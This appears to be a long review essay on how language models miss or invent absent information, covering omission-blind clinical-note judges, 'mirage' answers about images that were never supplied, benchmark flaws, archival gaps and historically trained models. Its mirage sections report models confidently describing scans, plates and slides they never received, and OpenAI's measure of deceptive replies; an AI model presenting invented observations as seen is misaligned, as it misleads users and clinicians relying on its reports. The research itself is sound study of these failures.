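Results from outside medicine are similar. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had GPT-5.1 review answer keys after researchers had added wrong entries or removed correct ones. On keys for which the researchers knew every correct entry, the model caught wrong entries 28 percentage points more often than chance. It recovered missing entries only 4 points more often than chance, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The raw detection rates were much closer together because the model often suggested additions to keys that needed none.

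*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested models that judged worked solutions to problems. The models passed between 78% and 99% of solutions with a required step deleted. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. These results are weaker evidence of failure than they look, because the judges only had to decide whether the answer followed, and passing a solution is reasonable if the rest of it makes the missing step obvious.

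Models that answer questions can show the opposite pattern. Setiawan's small models almost never answered when the passages lacked the answer, but they often accepted a false answer planted in the passages. The opposite pattern probably arises because a question specifies which fact to look for. A model asked who sang a song can search the passages for a singer, but a judge asked whether a clinical note is complete isn't told whether to look for an allergy, a dose or an examination finding.

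Human reviewers may not have the same difficulty with omissions in particular. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. They had a different task and no source document, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the judges' results.

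### Asking about one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to point to. Changing its wording, asking it eight times instead of once, and having a program search for better prompts all failed to make the judges useful at their original settings, which allowed no reasoning.

It helped to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of presence checks, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" and "Does it record the dose?" The researchers tested two ways of doing this.

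One system works in separate steps. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The lists averaged about 38 facts.

The other is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them itself, and the model is given enough room to reason. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The prompt came from the automated search, which had tested it without any room to reason, so the model could not properly follow its main instruction.

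| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the doctor sees | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

The single prompt found more omissions at about a tenth of the cost per note, although its figures come from a majority vote over three runs. But the pipeline's flags are more useful to a doctor, who can check for one named fact instead of rereading the whole transcript.

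Even so, most incomplete notes go unflagged. Suppose that 30% of notes lack an important fact. A flag from the pipeline raises the probability of an omission to about 80%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 25%. With the single prompt, the figures are about 72% and 22%. A doctor would therefore be wrong to assume that an unflagged note is complete.

### Why the checks help

Giving a judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge had a discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.79.

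An overall score can also obscure a correct verdict about a single fact. If one fact out of 38 is missing, the share of facts present falls by less than three percentage points, a drop easily lost among minor differences between notes. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any note judged to lack a critical fact caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while flagging notes whose average score fell below a threshold caught 7.6%.

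More reasoning also raised the ordinary judge's discrimination on omissions, from 0.57 to 0.67. But its discrimination on added or altered content rose as well, so the difference remained. A judge using a Gemini model did better at flagging single notes, though it too was much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions.

Circularity is a concern because the pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them. The researchers respond that a simpler fact-checking method with its own prompts discriminated about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, who build evaluation tools commercially, so an independent replication would be valuable.

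Both methods almost always missed the removal when the note stated the fact in full elsewhere. Of the 57 notes like this in the main test, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. It is debatable whether these notes are incomplete. The remaining statement was usually under a different heading, so a doctor who read only the examination section might miss a finding mentioned in the plan, though one who read the whole note would probably see it.

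The false-alarm rates also rose sharply on real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those that an earlier review had cleared, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the cleared notes may have had omissions that the review missed. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the incomplete notes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a hospital would need to adjust the threshold using its own notes.

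A check for required facts can miss invented ones, because a note can contain both. The pipeline's coverage score was much worse than an ordinary judge at detecting additions and alterations, so a hospital would need a separate check for invented content.

Open questions sometimes recover omitted information. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave GPT-4o short radiology scenarios that described a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening problem. The model mentioned the dangerous problem in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but in nearly all cases when asked for every significant finding. In a test of 24 scenarios, a second model with open-ended instructions restored every omitted finding. It may not have needed a list because a collapsed lung in a short scenario is much easier to notice than one allergy mentioned in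 a long consultation.

### Checking memory against a list

Presence checks work on a clinical note because the transcript supplies a list of items to look for and the note can be searched for them. A model answering from memory has neither a list nor a text to search. Fu and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to a fact that was missing from training, because the training documents are no longer in the model's input and so have no attention keys. So a model could score 100% on AbsenceBench and still invent the founder of an obscure newspaper.

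A model could still do something similar by listing the facts that town descriptions usually include, such as the founding date, the population and the first printing press, and checking whether it has information on each before describing an undocumented town. This would at least replace a vague question about what information it lacks with specific ones, which the internal signals of familiarity might help to answer.

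But a careful search of a note for an allergy it doesn't mention finds nothing, whereas a model trying to recall when the town's press opened can produce a plausible year even if it never learned the date. The check would then wrongly count the fact as known. The list would also come from towns that people had written about, so it might leave out whatever was unusual about this one.

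## Images that were never supplied

Many chatbots run on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. If an image fails to upload, or a program drops it before passing the question on, the model receives a question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without an X-ray. This gap is in the input, like the missing page of the rental contract, but it should be much easier to notice because the whole source is absent.

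When asked about an image that was never supplied, models often answer anyway. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) credits Asadi and colleagues with naming this behaviour a *mirage*. The answer can be correct, but the model wrongly presents it as something it saw.

The original mirage study used Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories, including brain scans, skin lesions, licence plates, paintings and satellite views. The researchers sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no image and usually no other instructions. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The *mirage rate*, a kind of fabrication rate, is the share of replies that did neither, so a hedged guess doesn't count towards it.

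With no images supplied, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as exactly 98. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When three models were asked about the same missing astronomical photograph, one answered Saturn, one Mars and one the Moon. Like the three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, these answers look like choices among plausible options.

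Small additions to the prompt made mirages more common. Telling models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate in nearly every model, even though it might have prompted them to check for an image. Chat apps detected missing images more often than the same companies' models did through an API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" seemed to remove that advantage. The models apparently judged whether there was an image from the wording of the request. Similarly, a question about an invented term can lead a model to treat the term as real.

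### Invented findings and disease

To see what models invent in medical cases, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. The invented diagnoses tended to be serious diseases, including some that could trigger urgent follow-up.

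Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this reflects which images people collect. Medical images tend to enter a training set because they show something noteworthy, so the typical brain scan in the data is less healthy than the typical brain, which would be a form of survivorship bias. The request for a "final diagnosis" may also have encouraged the model to find something wrong. Mirages can also be reassuring. GPT-5 answered a more neutral question about a missing chest X-ray with a full report of a normal one, which would be the more dangerous mistake if the patient had a collapsed lung.

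### Passing image tests without images

The researchers also ran standard image benchmarks with the images removed. The table shows accuracy on three of them: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). The last column covers only the questions left after the cleaning procedure described below.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned test |
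|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 62% | 15% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 64% | 22% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 69% | 23% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 41% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 66% | 39% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% | 67% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81% | 73% |

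Random guessing would score about 20% to 25%, so the models got a lot from the text alone. The researchers also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but their own counts don't quite support this. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 percentage points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, its gain was also slightly larger than its score without images.

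The researchers took Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision models and the human radiologists. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training probably didn't include the test.

This is strong evidence of a flaw in ReXVQA. The wording of the questions and options must contain patterns that predict the right answer, so a high score doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray. The result is much weaker evidence about the leading models, which weren't trained on the same 100,000 questions. They may have read the X-rays and still scored lower than a model that had learned the question writers' habits.

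A correct answer without an image is not necessarily a failure either. A question that gives a patient's age, symptoms and history may have only one sensible answer, and the benchmark prompts told models that they *must* select an option, so a model that picks the most likely one has followed its instructions. The answer becomes a mirage when the model attributes it to a scan it was not given.

Benchmarks also differ in how much the image matters. Across the ten question sets that Ahmed and colleagues used, images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

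### Removing questions that don't need the image

The mirage researchers propose a procedure called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole test without images.
2. Remove any question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove anything else it gets right.
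4. Run the models on the remaining questions with images.

Without the optional step, B-Clean removed between 74% and 77% of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been good. If three models guess at random on five-option questions whose text contains no clues, at least one model will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean will remove all of those.

The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15% on MicroVQA is below the 20% that random guessing would get with five options. A model that can't make sense of an image will tend to repeat the guess it made without one, and the procedure has already removed every question where that guess was right. The researchers warn that the scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning.

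The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes involved GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished about two percentage points apart on 514 medical questions and one point apart on 428 university questions. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Telling the model to guess

In another experiment, GPT-5.1 answered the benchmark questions without images under two different prompts. The "mirage mode" prompt was the usual one and didn't mention that the image was missing. The "guess mode" prompt added that the image had been removed and asked the model to give its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 of the 30 subjects, guess mode did better in 5, and the two tied in 2.

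It seems odd that a model would do worse after being told, correctly, that the image is missing. The researchers suggest that it then reasons cautiously from the text, whereas when it behaves as if there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the questions. Inferring the typical picture for a question might be quite a good way to work out which answer the examiner had in mind.

The input lacked an image in both modes, so the model could have detected the absence both times. If it had already adjusted its approach in mirage mode, the extra sentence should have made little difference. The drop suggests that the absence didn't fully guide the model's answers until the prompt mentioned it. But the extra sentence also asked for a guess and a reason, and either request could have changed how carefully the model worked. A better comparison would mention the missing image without asking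 for a guess. Even then, the model might have a signal that the image is missing but not use it.

### Why OpenAI measured only 9%

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of its August launch announcement for GPT-5, had reported a much more encouraging result. OpenAI gave models questions from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed. The older o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 only 9%. Yet in the mirage study GPT-5 wrote a report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist.

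Training is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tasks in which the company removed important content, such as an image, from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The CharXiv test closely resembles those tasks. A question about one particular chart may also be harder to answer from general knowledge than "What is the common name of this plant?", where a model can always guess a popular answer.

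The two tests also used different model settings and counted different things. The 9% is for the reasoning version of GPT-5, while the mirage study ran some GPT models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI counted responses that a classifier labelled deceptive, and it defines deception as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or actions. The mirage study counted any reply that didn't mention the missing image or express doubt. If a model never noticed that the image was missing, its confident answer would count as a mirage but might not meet OpenAI's definition of deception.

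Output instructions also affect whether a model answers when an image is missing. Some CharXiv prompts demand a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to say that there is no chart. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time under strict requirements and 54% under lenient ones. OpenAI says the model had prioritized following the format over abstaining.

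That explains only part of the problem. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time under both sets of requirements, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent a number. Even with lenient requirements, GPT-5.2 did considerably worse than GPT-5.1. The rise from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% is harder to interpret, because by December OpenAI described the measure as whether the model *attempts* an answer, which may be a broader test. Still, GPT-5.2 clearly didn't keep GPT-5's low rate.

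### One failure or two

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5 with 2 billion parameters and a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion. They were interested in a less obvious case, in which a model has an image but answers as it would have without one. They worked as follows:

1. They put each question to the model with its image and again without it.
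2. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model said without the image that it couldn't answer, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage". They left out unclear cases.
3. They reworded each question in four ways and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another didn't. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question.
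4. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of reply apart from the model's hidden states while the image was present.

Chance accuracy was 50%. The simple probes were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 58% to 67% for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The probes therefore detected information beyond the wording, but not always much. On MedXpertQA, the probe for Ovis scored 68% and the word-based classifier 67%.

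Another kind of probe used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, and reached 97% for Ovis on a radiology test called VQA-RAD. The setup makes a high score easier to reach, because the labels came from comparing the two replies, and the hidden states include those for the words of the replies. Similar replies tend to produce similar hidden states, regardless of why the replies are similar.

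The labels are doubtful too, because an answer can count as mirage-like even when the model used the image. For example, a model might guess "no pneumonia" without an X-ray, then give the same answer after analyzing an X-ray that shows clear lungs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages come from two failures. In what they call "textual biases", the model answers from the question alone, without regard to any image. In "spurious images", it builds a false representation of an image and answers from that. Rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues might fix textual biases, but it wouldn't stop a model from inventing an image.

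Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text helps least. They measured this with:

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) measures how much the question's text raises the model's confidence in the correct answer. For Ovis, it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

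If VQA-RAD mirages are mostly false images and the other benchmarks mix both kinds, a single probe should be less accurate on the mixture. But when the researchers trained probes only on questions that seemed to need an image, accuracy on the other two benchmarks didn't improve. They also found no detectable signal in the part of the model that first processes images, so any false image would have to form later. They call the distinction a hypothesis, which seems right. Testing it would require changing the supposed false image inside the model and seeing whether the answer changed too.

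### Newer models and the wrong image

The most recent results for leading models come from a related test in *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models questions with the right image, a black image, an unrelated image from the same field, or one from a different field. The paper reports mirages as a share of all questions, including the quarter that had the right image. The table converts these figures to a share of the questions with a black or unrelated image.

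| Model | Mirage rate, ordinary prompt | Called the image related when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | nearly 100% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. The judge checked only whether a reply expressed uncertainty, so a model that confidently and accurately described the wrong image could still count as having a mirage. Even so, the contrast between the columns is large for the three strongest models. They usually identified that an image didn't fit the question when the prompt asked them to classify it, but they rarely mentioned this unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly explained invented terms that it had classified as unreal.

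Comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, don't seem to be public. Claude Mythos Preview rarely invented content in Anthropic's test of missing attachments and unfilled placeholders, but some of the prompts in that test didn't involve images.

Ahmed and colleagues explain why ordinary training doesn't solve this. Write A for the answer, Q for the question, V for the image and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer. A model that ignores images but is otherwise ideal has an extra training loss of:

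H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose an image always settles a yes/no question. If the text gives no hint, ignoring the image adds about 0.69 nats to the average loss. If the text alone makes one answer 90% likely, ignoring the image adds about 0.33, so training pushes the model less strongly to use it. Ordinary training also contains no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model isn't trained to handle them in any particular way. These two facts suggest that the model answers such a question as if it had the most likely image for it.

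They therefore added such cases to the training data. Each of 3,000 questions appeared with four different images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The target response was to answer when the image was correct and decline otherwise. Combined with an earlier training stage that taught models to match questions to images, this cut mirage rates across ten open models from 45–88% to 3–18%. General training in refusing questions didn't have the same effect.

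The drawback was that the model also declined questions it should have answered. In four runs that differed only in their random starting point, it wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the correct image. A developer could therefore follow the same procedure twice and get quite different models.

Mirages on black images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image from the same field. Miah and colleagues had similar trouble with a separate program that compares each question with its image. On one set of chest X-rays, it distinguished the right X-ray from another patient's with an AUROC of 0.497, no better than chance. A question such as "Is there fluid around the lungs?" fits any chest X-ray, so neither the question nor the image may reveal a mix-up, even when compared. An app can detect a missing image by counting attachments, but to detect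 another patient's X-ray, a hospital would have to check whose it is before the model sees it.

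## People and events missing from the historical record

If a laundress died in 1860 without leaving a letter, nobody can ask her now what she thought of her employer, and no larger training set will include her opinion. A hospital that loses an X-ray, by contrast, can look for it or take another.

The Society of American Archivists notes that many writers on archival silence point to the influence of the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. In his 1995 book *Silencing the Past*, he argued that silences enter history at four moments. A strike by laundresses could drop out at any of them:

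1. *The making of sources.* The laundry's owner writes down the lost income, but the strikers write nothing.
2. *The making of archives.* The owner's ledgers go to the county archive, and a striker's diary goes in the bin.
3. *The making of narratives.* A historian of the town uses the ledgers but leaves out the strike.
4. *The making of history "in the final instance".* Later generations decide which narratives matter, and schools teach the town's past as the story of its factory owners.

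Trouillot saw silencing as something people do and argued that different silences need different remedies. Digitising the archive could recover a strike that historians overlooked, but not one that nobody wrote down. Some communities also choose to keep their records out of archives, so a model that fills those gaps may supply what they preferred to withhold.

Much of a model's training text about the past consists of histories, encyclopedias and web pages, which come from the last two stages and so omit what was lost at any of the four. Surviving sources can also mislead. A plantation ledger may name an enslaved woman, but it describes her as her owner saw her.

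### Letters that survive and letters that don't

Suppose that the landowners in one county wrote 100,000 letters in a decade, and the farm labourers there wrote the same number. The landowners' families kept theirs in country houses, and 20% survive, compared with only 0.5% of the labourers' letters. Suppose also that 10% of the landowners' letters and 60% of the labourers' mention hunger, and that mentioning hunger doesn't affect whether a letter survives.

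| | Letters written | Of these, mention hunger | Letters surviving | Of these, mention hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Labourers | 100,000 | 60,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Both | 200,000 | 70,000 (35%) | 20,500 | 2,300 (11%) |

The labourers wrote half the letters but only 2.4% of those that survive. If we trained a model on the surviving letters and asked it for a typical letter from the county, it would mention hunger about 11% of the time, although 35% of all the letters written mentioned it. The model would be perfectly calibrated to its training data, so training it for longer on the same letters wouldn't help.

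Asking for a *labourer's* letter avoids part of the problem, because the model could learn from the 500 surviving letters that 60% of such letters mention hunger. But the user has to think to ask for one, and the model has only a fortieth as many letters to learn from.

A statistician who knew the survival rates could correct the overall figure by dividing each count by its rate:

2,000 ÷ 0.2 + 300 ÷ 0.005 = 10,000 + 60,000 = 70,000

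That is 35% of the 200,000 letters written. But the surviving letters don't show the survival rates. The same pile could have come from a county where landowners wrote 200,000 letters, labourers wrote 5,000, and 10% of each survived. In that county, the right answer would be 11%. To tell the two cases apart, we would need something like postal records, just as Wald needed to know how many planes had set out.

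Even correct survival rates for each group might not be enough. Perhaps parish officials kept labourers' letters that asked for help, so letters mentioning hunger survived more often than the rest. If 30,000 labourers' letters mentioned hunger and 1% of those survived, while the other 70,000 survived at about 0.29%, we would still have 300 letters that mention hunger and about 200 that don't. The labourers' overall survival rate would still be 0.5%, so the correction would still give 35%, but the true figure would be 20%. If none of a group's letters survive, the correction can't estimate how many mentioned hunger.

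### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers now train models only on historical text, which should prevent the models from learning about later events. A modern model asked what people expected in 1913, by contrast, has already learned about the First World War.

For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.68% of the text, and British Library books make up 1.69%. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, makes up 0.36%, and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, make up 0.07%.

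The trials are probably one of the better sources in this collection for the speech of servants and labourers, though shorthand writers took it down and the speakers were in court. The collection has about 1,350 tokens from the Harvard books for every token from the trials. Parliament also influenced the model's conversation. One set of training examples included 30 longer dialogues, and half of them used politicians' own words as the replies for the model to imitate.

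Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the collection centres on the United States and Britain and leaves out other English-speaking regions and other languages. They call the result "one possible 1913 worldview", which seems right, although it mainly reflects people who published books that a major library kept.

The model isn't especially accurate about that world either. The researchers asked only about events from Wikipedia's timelines that a modern Gemini model could describe and date correctly. The better of the two chat versions gave correct details and the right year for 6.2% of the events before its cut-off, or 20.3% if the year is ignored. These events passed through all four of Trouillot's stages, so the test can't measure how accurate the model is about people whom Wikipedia leaves out.

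The same test included events after the cut-off, to check whether modern information had leaked into the training data. No model trained on old text gave correct details for more than 0.9% of them. This result doesn't show how often the models fabricate, because a model that invented a detailed but false account of a 1950s event would count as having no leak.

A larger model called talkie did better on the events before its own cut-off, at 34.5% with the year and 53.3% without. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose 1930 as the cut-off because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

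Despite its name, the model talkie-1930 mixes ideas from across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so an answer may not represent any single moment. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, its replies sometimes give the current president as Herbert Hoover and sometimes as "Mr. Buchanan", with Mr Lincoln expected to succeed him.

### The argument over talkie

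*The Archive is Not a Toy*, by Polay, Farr and Jack, published on the website Active History in July 2026, criticises the language model talkie. They argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate its training data, and that its answers then stand in for the past in general. When they asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, talkie answered no and defended segregation. It also told a user that women are intellectually inferior to men.

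They blame the choice of material that was easy to find and ready to use. Much of the past was never printed, much of what was printed hasn't been digitized, and most scanned handwriting hasn't been transcribed. Farr says she raised the gaps with two of talkie's makers five months before the release, and that they considered the issue outside the project's scope.

Levine and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the critique. In their original announcement, though, they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more diverse perspectives, and warn that talkie reflects the values of its training texts and can produce offensive output. The chat page now hides some answers behind a notice that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues argue that it would be more accurate to warn users that the answer is probably incomplete and reflects a narrow perspective.

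I think they are right about the notice. A user who sees a segregationist answer labelled "inappropriate" learns that it is offensive, but not that black parents and teachers in 1930 would have answered differently. They are less convincing when they attribute the remark about women largely to the white elite, because many people outside the elite held the same prejudice. Reliable opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, so nobody can say exactly how common such views were in 1930, even by questioning talkie.

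The critique also relies on a handful of examples, and its description of the training data is partly an inference, since the makers haven't released that data. But the announcement's list of sources supports the main point that these models can represent people who were published in English and the people those writers chose to describe. A Welsh-speaking miner or a woman in colonial Lagos may appear, but usually as described by someone else.

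Training only on old text also excludes most of the later research into these gaps. Polay and colleagues point to scholars who have mapped enslaved people's lives from colonial ledgers and reconstructed Indigenous histories from oral traditions. A modern model can learn from that work, so it may be better at identifying what is missing from the records of 1850 than a model trained on those records alone.

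Modern transcription tools can also introduce errors before training starts. Levine and colleagues found that new AI systems for transcribing scanned pages were more accurate than older software but tended to insert modern facts into the text. A model trained on these transcriptions would then learn the insertions as if they dated from 1900.

### Comparing models with independent records

Researchers can use census data to check how well models represent at least some of the people who left no letters. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* (2026) compared census data with six models' accounts of which jobs Americans did between 1850 and 2024. The accounts matched the census well for 1850–1880 and for 1950 onwards, but poorly for 1900–1940. All six models showed this pattern despite differing in size and design, which suggests that the training data caused it.

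The study's explanation is that copyright restricts access to original sources from the early twentieth century, and little about the period is online. This explanation fits the 1930s better than the 1900s, since American works from the 1900s have been out of copyright for decades. Another possibility is that the mix of jobs changed quickly in those years, so a model interpolating between better-documented periods would get it wrong.

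Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found direct signs of that kind of blending in economic statistics. Models recalled some recent figures precisely but did worse with older ones. They sometimes mixed the first published figure with later revisions, or mixed figures from neighbouring periods. For example, if unemployment was 4% one year and 8% the next, a blended answer for either year might be 6%, a figure that appeared in no report.

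A model can match the census and still give a poor picture of the past. In 1850, the census recorded occupations only for free men over 15, so a model that reproduced those figures perfectly could leave out the work of women and of the millions of people then enslaved.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) examines what models get wrong about the world's writing systems. Fukui asked four models from different companies, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, ten yes/no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it runs from right to left or began as pictures. He compared the 12,000 answers with a database he had built earlier. The models were right between 74.5% and 81.5% of the time.

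All four models were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on only five or six. In 137 of these cases, the models attributed a feature to a script that, according to the database, lacked it, and in the other 35 they missed a feature that the script had. For instance, all four answered that the Thaana script of the Maldives and the Manchu script are used for religion, although both developed for administration.

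Fukui argues that the models share these errors because they learned from the same kinds of text. Missionaries, ethnographers and travel writers described unfamiliar scripts as ancient, sacred or pictorial, and their descriptions are far easier to find online than anything written in those scripts. If Fukui is right, the models have interpolated from the scripts that outsiders wrote about most.

This is plausible, but the numbers probably overstate it. The question about religion accounts for 75 of the 172 shared errors, and Fukui accepts that experts could reasonably disagree about the right answers. The traditional Mongolian script, another of his examples, has a long history in Buddhist texts, so "yes" seems a fair reply. Any mistake in the database would also make four correct models look wrong together.

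Without the religion question, 97 shared errors remain, of which 62 are invented features and 35 are missed ones. The imbalance may arise partly because "no" is the correct answer more often than "yes", which would give models more chances to invent a feature than to miss one. The shared errors are better evidence of similar blind spots across models than of a special tendency to embellish.

### Filling gaps on purpose

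Some scholars argue that historians should imagine what the archive left out. Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies, wrote in 2008 about an enslaved girl called Venus, who survives in the record as little more than a name in a case against a slave ship's captain. In Hartman's approach, which she calls critical fabulation, the writer uses the surviving evidence to tell a story about what might have happened, while making clear that it is speculation.

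The argument for Hartman's approach is that relying strictly on documents repeats the archive's exclusions. Historians who write only what the records support can write a biography of the captain but only a line about Venus, because the people who made the records cared about the captain. Hartman's approach differs from a chatbot giving an invented year without comment, because she doesn't treat the resulting story as fact.

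Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested whether language models could help with this work. They needed real people whose lives the models hadn't already learned about, so they started from a collection of more than 20,000 documents by and about black writers and thinkers, many of them hard to obtain. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They searched the public training data of a family of open models called OLMo 2 and removed the 21% of documents that had too many matches.
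2. They looked for people who appeared in at least three of the remaining documents but fewer than 100 times in the training data. After removing people with only passing mentions, they had 156 "hidden figures".
3. OpenAI's o3 model read the documents about each person and wrote a timeline, typically with six events of one sentence each.
4. The researchers hid one event at a time and asked other models to reconstruct it from the rest of the timeline and the approximate date. In some runs, they also revealed what type of event was missing.
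5. A program compared each reconstruction with the hidden event and marked it correct if the two were similar enough.

OpenAI's GPT-5-chat scored highest, at 59.7%, and most models scored below 50%. Scores depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included the type of event, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored from 24.5% to 58.8%, depending on the other instructions.

Models did best on a person's roles, such as a job or an office, with an average of 44.8%. They did worst, at 24.9%, on what the person thought or believed, which is also what the records leave out about people like Venus. The models also tended to fail on the same events. At least 15 of the 19 models failed on each of 38.5% of the events, so comparing several models' answers might not reveal an error.

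A score of nearly 60% for reconstructing an unknown life may be less impressive than it sounds, because an event counts as correct if it is similar to the real one. The similarity measure emphasises the storyline, so "she took a teaching post in Alabama" might pass even if the post was in Georgia. One student's judgements about which pairs were alike determined the threshold. It would help to know how often an event from somebody else's timeline would pass, because a safe guess about teaching or joining a church could fit many of these people.

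The task also gives models more information than an archive would, since it specifies that one event is missing and roughly when it took place. Most gaps in archives are unmarked. Sui and colleagues consider finding the gaps a separate, harder problem and leave it for later.

The biggest limitation is survivorship bias. Researchers can score a reconstruction only if a record of the event survives, so they had to use people with several documents each, which would have excluded Venus. If unrecorded events differ from recorded ones, a model could do well on this test and still be wrong about the unrecorded ones. When experts checked 30 of the timelines, 98.3% of the event summaries were correct, but only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

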